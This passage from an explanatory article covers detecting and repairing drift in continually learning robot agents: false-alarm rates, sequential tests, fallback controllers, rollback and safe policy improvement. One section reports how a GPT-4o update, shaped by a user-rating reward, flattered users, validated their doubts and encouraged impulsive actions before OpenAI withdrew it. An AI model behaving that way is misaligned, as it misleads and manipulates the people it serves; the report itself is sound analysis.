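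Some earlier results may therefore be too high, such as those of Aljaafari and colleagues, who compared steps before and after a change in the same episode. DEEDEE's lead may still be real, since DEXTER passed the check with normal episodes and DEEDEE wasn't among the detectors tested. The ranking for small changes should also be rechecked. At the mildest level in the ACTI study, PEDM scored 0.83 and DEXTER 0.78. Nasvytis and colleagues had found the reverse order, but with different environments and faults.

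The 0.958 figure covers only the four faults whose severity the researchers could control in all six environments. It excludes late readings and faults tied to a particular action, the two hardest cases in OOD-RL-Bench. ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 for late readings in LunarLander. All six environments were simulations.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real changes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of shifted episodes and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and that 1 episode in 1,000 is shifted. In 100,000 episodes:

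| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{shifted}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95+4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 normal episode in 1,050. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead operators to ignore real ones.

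The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common shifts are. If the robot moves to a new factory where half the episodes are shifted, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Adding a second check also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. At the original rate of shifts, requiring both checks to raise an alarm would still catch 90% of shifts, and about 27% of the double alarms would be correct. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because two checks on the same sensors often make the same mistake.

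The detectors tested so far are less accurate than the one in this example. With a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal time steps, PEDM also flagged 38% of normal steps in OOD-RL-Bench, and ACTI flagged 13% in its own study. These rates are per step, so even a detector that flags only 5% of normal steps produces an average of 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step episode. Operators therefore need to know whether a published false-alarm rate refers to steps or episodes.

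### How long detection takes

Detection delay is the time between a change and the first alarm after it. A common way to trade speed against false alarms is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the current prediction error, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. Suppose $\nu$ is 1, $k$ is 0.2 and the alarm goes off when $g$ reaches 2. If a stiff drawer raises the error to 1.5, each step adds 0.3 to $g$ and the alarm goes off on the seventh step. A single error of 2.5 adds only 1.3, and $g$ then falls by 0.2 per step once the error returns to its average. Lowering the threshold to 1 would cut the delay to four steps, but the single error would also set off the alarm.

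PEDM's detection delay seems to depend heavily on the alarm threshold, though the two studies that measured it also used different faults. PEDM took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm in OOD-RL-Bench, where the threshold was very strict, but only 12.5 in the ACTI study, where about 5% of normal steps exceeded it. The shorter delay is less impressive than it looks, because a program that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would wait only 19 steps on average. A real detector's false alarms tend to come in clusters, so waiting for one would usually take longer than 19 steps.

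For an arm that takes ten steps a second, 272 steps is 27 seconds. If learning is on, the arm trains on the new situation for all of that time. The detector also has to score each step within 100 milliseconds. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step in the ACTI study, while ACTI took about 2 microseconds.

An agent may also go a long time without encountering a change. The DreamerV2 agent kept avoiding harmless lava, so it never collected the evidence a detector would need.

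### Unfamiliar doesn't always mean dangerous

An arm may work perfectly well on a table with a new cloth, and it may always have dropped one particular cylinder that appeared throughout its training. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three things an operator might want to monitor, using the example of a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands:

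- whether conditions are within the limits the designers set, such as the permitted weather
- whether the input resembles the training data
- whether the model is likely to give a wrong answer

Hodge and colleagues illustrate these differences with a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was built for. A rare European sign is within them, but training may have included too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that appeared often in training, and a detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss that problem.

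Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to frozen policies, but an agent that keeps learning changes its own behaviour and therefore the sequences of states it visits. A detector based on window statistics might raise an alarm even though the surroundings are the same. PEDM should be less sensitive to changes in behaviour, because the effect of a given action doesn't depend on the policy that chose it. For the same reason, it could miss policy drift. If the arm learns to open its gripper too early at the table, the cylinder falls as the model predicts, and the score stays low.

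## How can a change in the policy be detected?

Once the cylinder is back on an open table, a detector of unfamiliar input gives a low score, because the table looks just as it did in training. The arm may still drop the cylinder because of what it learned at the drawer. Detecting that change requires testing the policy itself.

The problem won't show up in the training reward. While the arm practises on the drawer, all its reward comes from the drawer, so the reward can rise steadily while the arm loses its ability to grasp cylinders, which are absent from this training.

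Bad results at the table don't prove that the policy has changed, either. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares the states an agent visits now with those it visited in earlier runs. If the policy is the same, a difference suggests that the world has changed, but if the agent has been learning, the difference could come from the policy or the world. An operator who has kept the base policy can run it again. If it now drops cylinders too, the likely cause is something like a worn gripper. If it still succeeds where the new policy fails, the new learning caused the failures.

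### Re-running old tasks

The most direct test is to repeat the old tasks after an update, with learning switched off so that the test doesn't turn into practice. Suppose an arm learns three tasks in turn and someone measures its success rate on all of them at each stage:

| Stage | Cylinder | Drawer | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the cylinder | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
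| After training on the drawer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After training on stacking | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With $R_{j,i}$ again standing for success on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and $R_{0,i}$ for success before any training, three averages summarise the table:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average performance} &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} = \frac{0.50+0.80+0.85}{3} \approx 0.72\\
\text{forgetting} &= \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(R_{i,i}-R_{T,i}) = \frac{0.45+0.10}{2} \approx 0.28\\
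\text{forward transfer} &= \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}(R_{i-1,i}-R_{0,i}) = \frac{0.05+0.30}{2} \approx 0.18
\end{aligned}$$

Forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed. Forward transfer here means how well the arm does a task before training on it. *Continual Robot Learning* (Powers, 2023) uses the same definition. Other researchers, including Wołczyk and colleagues in their work with a robot arm, measure forward transfer by comparing the agent's learning speed with that of an agent trained from scratch.

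An operator needs all three numbers, as a benchmark built on the video game *Doom* shows. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, in *COOM* (2023), trained SAC agents on sequences of four or eight tasks and scored them from 0 (a random agent) to 1 (an agent fully trained on that task). These are averages over five sequences, with forward transfer measured by learning speed:

| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
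|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| EWC | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| PackNet | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Judged by forgetting alone, EWC looks perfect. But it made the agents learn new tasks much more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

Papers don't always use these names for the same measures. Tomilin and colleagues define average performance as an average over all of training, yet their best score on eight varied tasks is 0.89. Their agents scored low on each task before training on it, so an average over all of training couldn't exceed about 0.56. The published scores were probably measured at the end of training.

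Testing can also take too long to be practical. The *Doom* agents played 10 episodes of every task after every 1,000 training steps. For eight tasks of 200,000 steps each, that comes to 128,000 test episodes, which would take 89 days on a robot that needs a minute per episode. Powers proposes testing each task only three times: just before the agent trains on it, just after, and at the end of all training. With 10 episodes per test, that comes to about 240 episodes for eight tasks, which would take the same robot four hours.

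Three tests can show that an agent has lost a skill, but not which later task caused the loss. An agent that keeps learning after release also has no "end of all training" at which to test it. If an operator wants to check every old skill after each new task, the number of tests again grows with the square of the number of tasks.

Some skills are also hard to test because they are needed only late in a longer task, at a point a weakened agent may never reach. Wołczyk and colleagues addressed this in NetHack by saving the positions in which the expert bot first entered a level and starting 200 test games from them. This let them measure the agent's skill at the Sokoban puzzle even when it could no longer reach the puzzle by itself.

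### How many episodes does a test need?

Ten episodes can reveal a collapse but not a modest decline. Suppose the base policy succeeds 95% of the time and the operator wants to notice a fall to 90%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (counting errors in both directions) and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, the number of episodes for each version is about

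$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar p = 0.925$, so

$$n = \frac{(1.960\times 0.3725 + 0.842\times 0.3708)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 435$$

At a minute per episode, testing both versions takes over 14 hours, for one skill.

| Success falls from 95% to | Episodes per version |
|---|---|
| 94% | about 8,200 |
| 90% | about 435 |
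| 75% | about 49 |
| 50% | about 15 |

If the operator has already run the base policy enough times to be nearly certain of its 95% success rate, about 185 episodes of the new version are enough. But if the gripper has worn since those runs, the effect would look like policy drift.

Starting both versions from the same situations can further reduce the number of trials needed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) do this with simulated robots in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*. They apply McNemar's test, which uses only the starts where the two versions got different results. Suppose the old policy succeeds from 95 of 100 starts and the new one from 88. If these were separate samples and the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 0.08. Suppose also that the new policy failed at seven starts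 where the old one succeeded, and never the reverse. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of all seven favoring the same version would be $2\times 0.5^7 \approx 0.016$. Pairing is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot someone has to put the cylinder back in the same place each time.

Averaging over several policy changes can also hide large individual effects. In Qin and colleagues' main test, two robot arms fit a peg into a hole, with a separate network for each phase of the job. The researchers trained four versions of each network and swapped one version for another. For the network that reaches towards the hole, the average effect of a swap was indistinguishable from zero, yet single swaps raised the success rate of the whole job by as much as 55 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 59. One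 version was far better than the rest, so the gains from putting it in cancelled the losses from taking it out.

### Testing after every update

An agent that learns continually needs testing again and again, and this breaks the promise of a 5% false-alarm rate. If 20 updates leave a skill untouched and each gets its own independent test, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

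Lowering the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90% then needs about 830 episodes per version of the policy.

Repeated testing also raises the false-positive rate within a single comparison. People who get an unclear result tend to run a few more episodes and test again. Testing five times, at even intervals as the data come in, raises a nominal 5% rate to about 14%.

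Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. STEP, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed for comparing two robot policies, works as follows:

1. The operator sets the false-alarm rate and the largest number of trials they can afford, say 5% and 200 trials of each policy.
2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the trials, which allows 0.025% for each.
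3. For each point in the test, a program calculates which pairs of success counts would be so unlikely between equally good policies that stopping there keeps the risk within the amount allowed so far.
4. The operator runs one trial of each policy, checks the counts against this list, and either stops with a verdict or carries on.

In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded towels using two policies saved from the same training run, one after 10,000 steps and the other after 80,000. The earlier policy succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. The researchers ran 50 trials per policy, but STEP and two other sequential methods each needed 17 to 23 to detect the difference. In another comparison, two robot models put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, and 100 trials each were not enough to detect a difference. The formula above gives a requirement of about 490 trials per model.

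Unlike STEP, the SAVI method doesn't need a maximum number of trials, so it suits a test with no planned end, but it needed more trials to settle some close comparisons. In a simulated task where the two policies succeeded 40% and 56% of the time, SAVI took 192 trials and STEP took 131. All these figures are for trials scored only as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) covers comparisons that use more detailed scores.

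A sequential test covers one comparison, so the operator still has to divide the false-alarm rate among updates. An operator who only compares each new version with the one before it can also miss a large loss. If each of 20 updates lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, success falls from 95% to 85%. Detecting the first of those drops would take about 31,000 episodes per version, and each later one would take more. Detecting the total drop, by comparing the twentieth version with the original base policy, would take about 140 episodes per version.

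### Comparing choices in stored situations

A policy's choices are much easier to check than its results, because the arm doesn't have to move. Before the arm starts on the drawer, the operator records situations from the old task and the base policy's action probabilities, as for behavioural cloning. After an update, the operator runs the new network on the same recordings and first calculates the average KL divergence between its action probabilities and the base policy's. Luo and colleagues proved that this old-task divergence limits how much the agent can have lost.

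If the recordings contain only the actions that the base policy took, the operator can check how probable the new policy finds them. On average, the fall in log-probability is the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\bigl[\ln\pi_0(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr] = D_{KL}(\pi_0\parallel\pi_\theta)$$

Without the base policy's own probabilities, the operator can still follow $\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ from one update to the next.

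Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the base policy doing the last job in their robot sequence, then calculated how probable each recorded action was under the fine-tuned policy at several points in fine-tuning. They found that some correct actions were still probable after the arm's success rate had fallen to zero.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, and the policy still chooses correctly with probability 0.99 at 45 of them but only 0.3 at the other five. The average probability of a correct choice is 0.92. The chance of getting every step right is

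$$0.99^{45}\times 0.3^5 \approx 0.0015$$

An average KL divergence can also hide a large change that affects only a few situations. Suppose an operator compares the old and new policies on 1,000 stored situations from ten attempts at picking up a cylinder. The policies differ only at the ten moments when the gripper should close, where the probability of closing has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. The average divergence is 0.018 nats, not much more than if every probability had slipped from 0.9 to 0.85. The operator should therefore check the situations with the largest divergence as well as the average.

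Comparing a policy with recorded actions can also make a skill look lost when the agent has it. When the arm in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiment relearned its task in a different way, its success recovered, but the probabilities it gave to the recorded actions didn't return to their old values. New attempts are needed to test whether the arm can do the task at all, because the recorded actions only show whether it still does the task in the old way.

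Contrary to what Qin and colleagues had hoped, differences in behaviour did not offer an easy way to find the network that mattered most to the peg-in-hole task. However, the versions they compared came from separate training runs, so they may have differed in many ways that had no effect on success. A policy and its own update start out much more alike, so this result may not apply to them.

A short test of each network on its own did help. The researchers had the new version control the whole job, accepted it if it did at least 10 points better than the old one, and rejected it if it did at least 10 points worse. They retested the full combination only in closer cases. Over 48 possible updates, this method agreed with the reference verdict 81% of the time, compared with 75% for retesting the full combination every time, and required half as much testing. The gain in accuracy is less well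 supported than the saving, because it amounts to only three updates and because the reference counted any failure to improve as a regression, while the full retest tolerated falls of up to 5 points.

### Offering choices that training never posed

A robot arm can keep all its skills and still pursue a new goal. Testing it with only a cylinder on the table won't reveal this change, just as testing in mazes with a single object didn't. The operator has to put out both the cylinder and another object, such as a bottle the arm later learned to fetch, and record which one the arm reaches for first, if either.

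The result means little unless the operator also runs the test on the base policy, which may always have preferred bottles. The operator should also swap the objects' sides between attempts, because a habit of reaching left could look like a preference for one object. The arm shouldn't learn from these attempts, since a reward for either choice would begin to create the preference the test is meant to measure.

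The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten objects to 190 for twenty, so most operators would have to choose which pairs to test. The most useful pairs probably combine an old goal with a newer one, or with an object that resembles the old goal in colour or shape.

### Situations nobody thought to test

All these tests cover only the skills that someone thought to list. If nobody remembers that the arm could also pick up a cylinder lying on its side, the tests won't show when it loses that ability.

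Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 65% chance that 435 random episodes won't include it.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, a program that searches for an agent's failures. DELTA first uses an existing tool to look for starting situations that make the agent crash or break a safety rule. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on the recordings from that search and looks for starting situations from which the challenger earns more reward than the original agent. It generates these by making small changes to situations that have already produced unusual behaviour or a large gap between the two agents' rewards. In five simulated environments, DELTA found an average of 2,518 starting situations per environment from which the challenger earned more.

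That total includes cases where the challenger won by the slightest margin, so it is a poor measure of how serious the faults were. He and colleagues also assume that the agent and its environment behave identically every time; if they didn't, a single win could be luck.

The method was not used to look for drift, but it would be easy to adapt. After an update, the operator can use the base policy as the challenger. If the base policy reliably beats the new one from a given starting state, the new policy has regressed there, even if nobody had listed the skill involved.

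A test suite built around one policy's weaknesses may miss another's, which is a problem when the policy keeps changing. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) therefore use a set of policies to select test cases that are solvable, varied and difficult.

Stored situations also go out of date. If the arm now approaches cylinders from the left, recordings of the old approach from the right cover positions it no longer enters, and a large divergence there may not matter. The recordings also lack the positions it now enters. The operator can record these by running the new policy at the table, then run the base policy's network on the recorded observations. Some divergence on these observations may only mean that the base policy never learned to approach from the left.

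### Changes that do no harm

Ordinary training changes many of an agent's choices for no obvious purpose. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of all states. A detector that counted changed actions would therefore be triggered constantly during ordinary training.

Many of these changes may occur where two actions are almost equally good. If two ways of gripping a cylinder work equally well, for example, a tiny update can reverse which one the policy prefers. For a policy that chooses at random between them, KL divergence handles this better than counting changes in the preferred action, because a shift in probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 counts as a change but has a KL divergence of only 0.0008. However, KL divergence doesn't show whether a large change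 is harmless, such as a complete switch from one good grip to another.

An operator can set a more sensible threshold by recording the divergence after several updates that left old skills intact in full tests. A divergence well above the recorded range is a reason to run the 435 episodes, but it isn't yet evidence of a loss.

Even an imperfect check can be worth having. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI models write the code that controls a robot and revise it over several rounds of trials. When the researchers removed the regression check on revisions, the robot did worse in later tests. Interference wasn't the cause, since the revisions changed code rather than a network's weights, but a revision that fixed one problem could still break something that had worked.

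## What can be done once an agent has drifted?

Suppose tests confirm that a robot arm now drops cylinders at an open table because of what it learned at a shut drawer. The operator may have a fraction of a second to prevent damage, perhaps a day to get a working policy back, and longer to repair the training. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning for this before release, with an update strategy that covers how to respond immediately to an alert, assess the impact and correct the fault.

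### Stopping, or switching to a simpler controller

The quickest response is to switch off learning and stop the machine. If only learning is switched off, the damaged policy still controls the machine. Stopping is usually possible for a robot arm at a table, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a person may need several seconds to take over. Machines like this need a second controller that is ready to act.

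The usual arrangement, called Simplex, has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller verified in advance, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers on dangerous machines and to update controllers while they were running. The simple controller can be as basic as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which is the backup in a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

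The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate this with a simulated rover whose backup starts by braking as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.8^2}{2\times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ m}$$

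to stop. It must also stay 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the gaps between its sensors add 0.01 m of uncertainty. At top speed, therefore, the backup can guarantee safety only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. The rover covers 0.08 m between one decision and the next, so if it is heading straight for an obstacle, the monitor has to switch before it gets closer than 0.49 m. If the monitor waited until 0.15 m, the rover would crash with its brakes fully on. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

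Some mistakes can't be undone. In another of their simulations, a learned controller delivers insulin to a person with diabetes, and the backup can only turn off the pump. It can't remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

Nesti and colleagues point out that one bad command could carry a machine past the point of recovery before the next check, so a monitor should judge the predicted next state rather than the current one. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) designed a fallback for robots that keep learning during use. It takes over at a boundary set well inside the true safety limit, to allow for delays from slow computation and slow motors.

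Simplex is less reliable when something new in the environment caused the drift, because the backup's guarantee depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Mao and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if that model is no longer accurate. If ice halved the rover's braking power, it would need 0.4 m to stop, and switching to the backup 0.41 m from the obstacle would leave it 1 cm of clearance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a backup with a proof of safety can also be hard to build. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex as a practical complement to testing when complete verification isn't feasible.

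A fallback also protects only against the dangers its monitor checks for. A robot arm that drops a cylinder two centimetres onto a table may never leave the safe region, so the monitor would keep the drifted policy in control.

### Restoring an earlier version

If the operator has saved the base policy, restoring it brings back the arm's grip exactly as it was, along with its inability to open the drawer. If learning is still on and nothing else has changed, the arm will encounter the drawer again and probably drift in the same way.

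The operator should restore the critic and the replay buffer along with the policy network. The critic and the buffer also changed during the agent's weeks at the drawer, and either, if left unrestored, could push the restored policy back towards its drifted behaviour.

The operator may not know which version to restore. Suppose they saved the policy after each of 20 updates, and one update caused the loss. Testing the middle version shows which half contains the bad update, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it in at most five tests, if every test result is correct. If every update did a little damage, the operator has to choose how much new learning to give up.

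### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, then released it as a finished version. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

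A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Neither signal has changed, but with equal weights the training favours flattery.

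The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small user trial suggested that people liked the new model, but that kind of trial relies partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was based on, so it was a poor check on whether the ratings were a good target. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

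The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with a robot, a fast, partial measure came before a slower, more complete one.

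In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. Restoring the old version fixed the product, but the next update could have had the same fault if the rewards and tests had stayed the same.

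### Repairing the policy

Repairing a drifted agent means recovering the old skill without losing the new one. The two-weight robot, which lost its old skill while learning to go left at an obstacle, shows how the options differ.

| Repair | Weights | Left at obstacle | Right in old situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.15, −3.80) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Restore the base policy | (3, 0) | 0.14 | 0.95 |
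| Average the old and new weights | (1.58, −1.90) | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Practise only the old situation | (3, −3.80) | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Practise both | (3, −5.93) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Retraining an agent only on the old situation repairs the old skill but damages the new one, because the updates also change how the agent behaves in the new situation. Training on both can recover both skills, so retraining should mix old and new experience or use another method that preserves old behaviour.

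Averaging the old and new weights needs no data and takes almost no time, but here it gives a mediocre policy. The robot's weights moved in a straight line during training, so the average matches the weights at an earlier point, and an operator could get the same result by restoring a version saved then. A deep network's weights usually follow a curved path, so the average may be better or worse than any saved version. If the new learning is in a low-rank correction, averaging halves the correction. An averaged policy needs testing like any other.

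A fallback controller can give the learned policy time to improve. In the design by Phan and colleagues, the policy keeps proposing actions while the fallback controller drives the rover. A simulator computes where each proposed action would have led, and the training program penalises those that would have made recovery impossible. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the policy. The researchers then tested the policy on its own from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before this retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of the original training improved the policy less.

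Researchers found that retraining was more stable when the replay buffer started with the experience from the original training. This is the same protection that replay gives elsewhere, though they didn't test separately for forgotten skills.

How the training program records the backup's interventions also matters. In a test with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained one network on data in which the backup's safe action replaced each dangerous one. When they tested the network without the backup, it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. A second network, trained on its own dangerous actions with a large penalty for each, did so in none. The first network had never learned that its own choices were bad. Similarly, Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls when the company discarded examples of them.

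Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, nevertheless put the backup's corrections into the learner's replay buffer. The pendulum result may not apply to their learner because, unlike the pendulum network, it is already trained when it starts and adds its actions to those of a fixed physics-based controller.

### Do forgotten skills come back faster?

An agent can sometimes relearn a forgotten task much faster than it first learned it, but not always. The pretrained robot model Pi0 regained a forgotten task in roughly a tenth of the original training steps. A small network, in the worst case, took nearly twice as long as it had the first time.

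Those models had all the original demonstrations. The simulated arm with four jobs had to relearn by trial and error, and its old training gave it little advantage over an untrained arm. An operator who has kept demonstrations therefore has more reason to hope for a quick repair than one who has kept only the reward.

### Testing an update before accepting it

Much of this trouble is avoidable if the agent learns in a copy while the present policy keeps working. The copy takes over only if it passes a test. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose such a test:

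1. The operator chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the present policy, and an acceptable risk $\delta$ of approving a policy that falls below it.
2. The program sets aside four fifths of the collected experience for testing and uses the rest to choose one candidate policy.
3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test data.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, the candidate replaces the present policy. Otherwise, the present policy stays.

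The program tests only one candidate because each extra one is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. With two candidates, the risk could be as high as $2\delta$.

One way to calculate the bound is a one-sided t-test:

$$\text{lower bound} = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the average result over $n$ attempts, $s$ is the standard deviation of the results and $t$ comes from a standard table.

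Suppose the arm's present policy succeeds 95% of the time at the open table and 10% of the time at the drawer. The operator gives the updated copy 200 supervised attempts at each task, with $\delta = 0.05$, so $t$ is about 1.65. It succeeds 188 times at the table. The standard deviation is 0.238, and the bound is

$$0.94 - 1.65\times\frac{0.238}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.91$$

| Task | Successes | Success rate | Lower bound | Minimum |
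|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Open table | 188 of 200 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The copy passes both tests and replaces the present policy. If it had succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at the table, its success rate would still have been 0.94, but the lower bound would have been 0.88 and the operator would have rejected it.

The minimum at the table is 0.90 instead of 0.95 because even a copy that had kept its skill perfectly would have only about a 5% chance of passing a test that required proof it was at least as good as before. The operator therefore has to decide how large a loss to tolerate.

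Testing each skill separately is an addition to the published method, which bounds a single overall score that can hide forgetting. If a copy's success rate rises from 10% to 90% at the drawer and falls from 95% to 60% at the table, and the two tasks are equally common, its average rises from 53% to 75%. Requiring a copy to pass both tests doesn't increase the risk of accepting one that is bad at either task, but it makes rejecting a good one more likely.

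### Testing a policy without running it

Thomas and colleagues can calculate the bound before the candidate controls anything, using records of what the present policy did. They multiply the return $G$ of each recorded attempt by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

so that attempts count for more if the new policy would have been more likely to make the same choices. This is called importance sampling. If the old policy gave a recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.8, that step contributes a factor of 1.6. After ten such steps, the attempt counts 110 times. A few attempts can then dominate the average, which makes the bound very loose.

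This method fails on the drawer if the old policy never opened it. The records then contain no successes to reweight, so the estimate for the new policy is zero no matter how good the policy is. The arm has to try the new policy under supervision instead.

In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the most cautious way of calculating the bound required hundreds of recorded attempts before an improved policy could pass, while a less cautious one could require as few as 50. Bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

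Later methods try to approve more good policies with the same data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that its estimator could accept policies that differed more from the current one than importance sampling could, with similar safety. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) keeps the current policy's choices where the data are too scarce to judge an alternative. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the acceptance rule to self-driving and compares the candidate's lower bound with an estimate of the current policy's performance. That estimate may be wrong. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) allows for such errors by calculating upper bounds as well as lower ones.

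The guarantee weakens when an agent updates often. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ updates was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. At five hours per cycle, Cursor's coding agent would make 20 updates in about four days.

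The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change, but many agents keep learning because it does. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes. For example, a copy that passed on last month's drawers may fail on this month's.

For that reason, the last step is to release the new policy for only a small share of jobs. Suppose a fleet of robot arms does 10,000 jobs a day and the new policy breaks something once in 1,000 jobs on average. Full release would cause about ten breakages a day. Releasing it to 5% of the fleet would cause about one every two days, and the operator would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one within five days. The GPT-4o trial showed that this works only if someone is measuring the right thing.

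### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

When a high-risk system is substantially modified, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The provider of a robot arm could therefore plan for it to learn to open new drawers within stated limits. An unplanned loss of its ability to grip would not be exempt, and could count as a substantial modification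 if the arm no longer met the Act's requirements.

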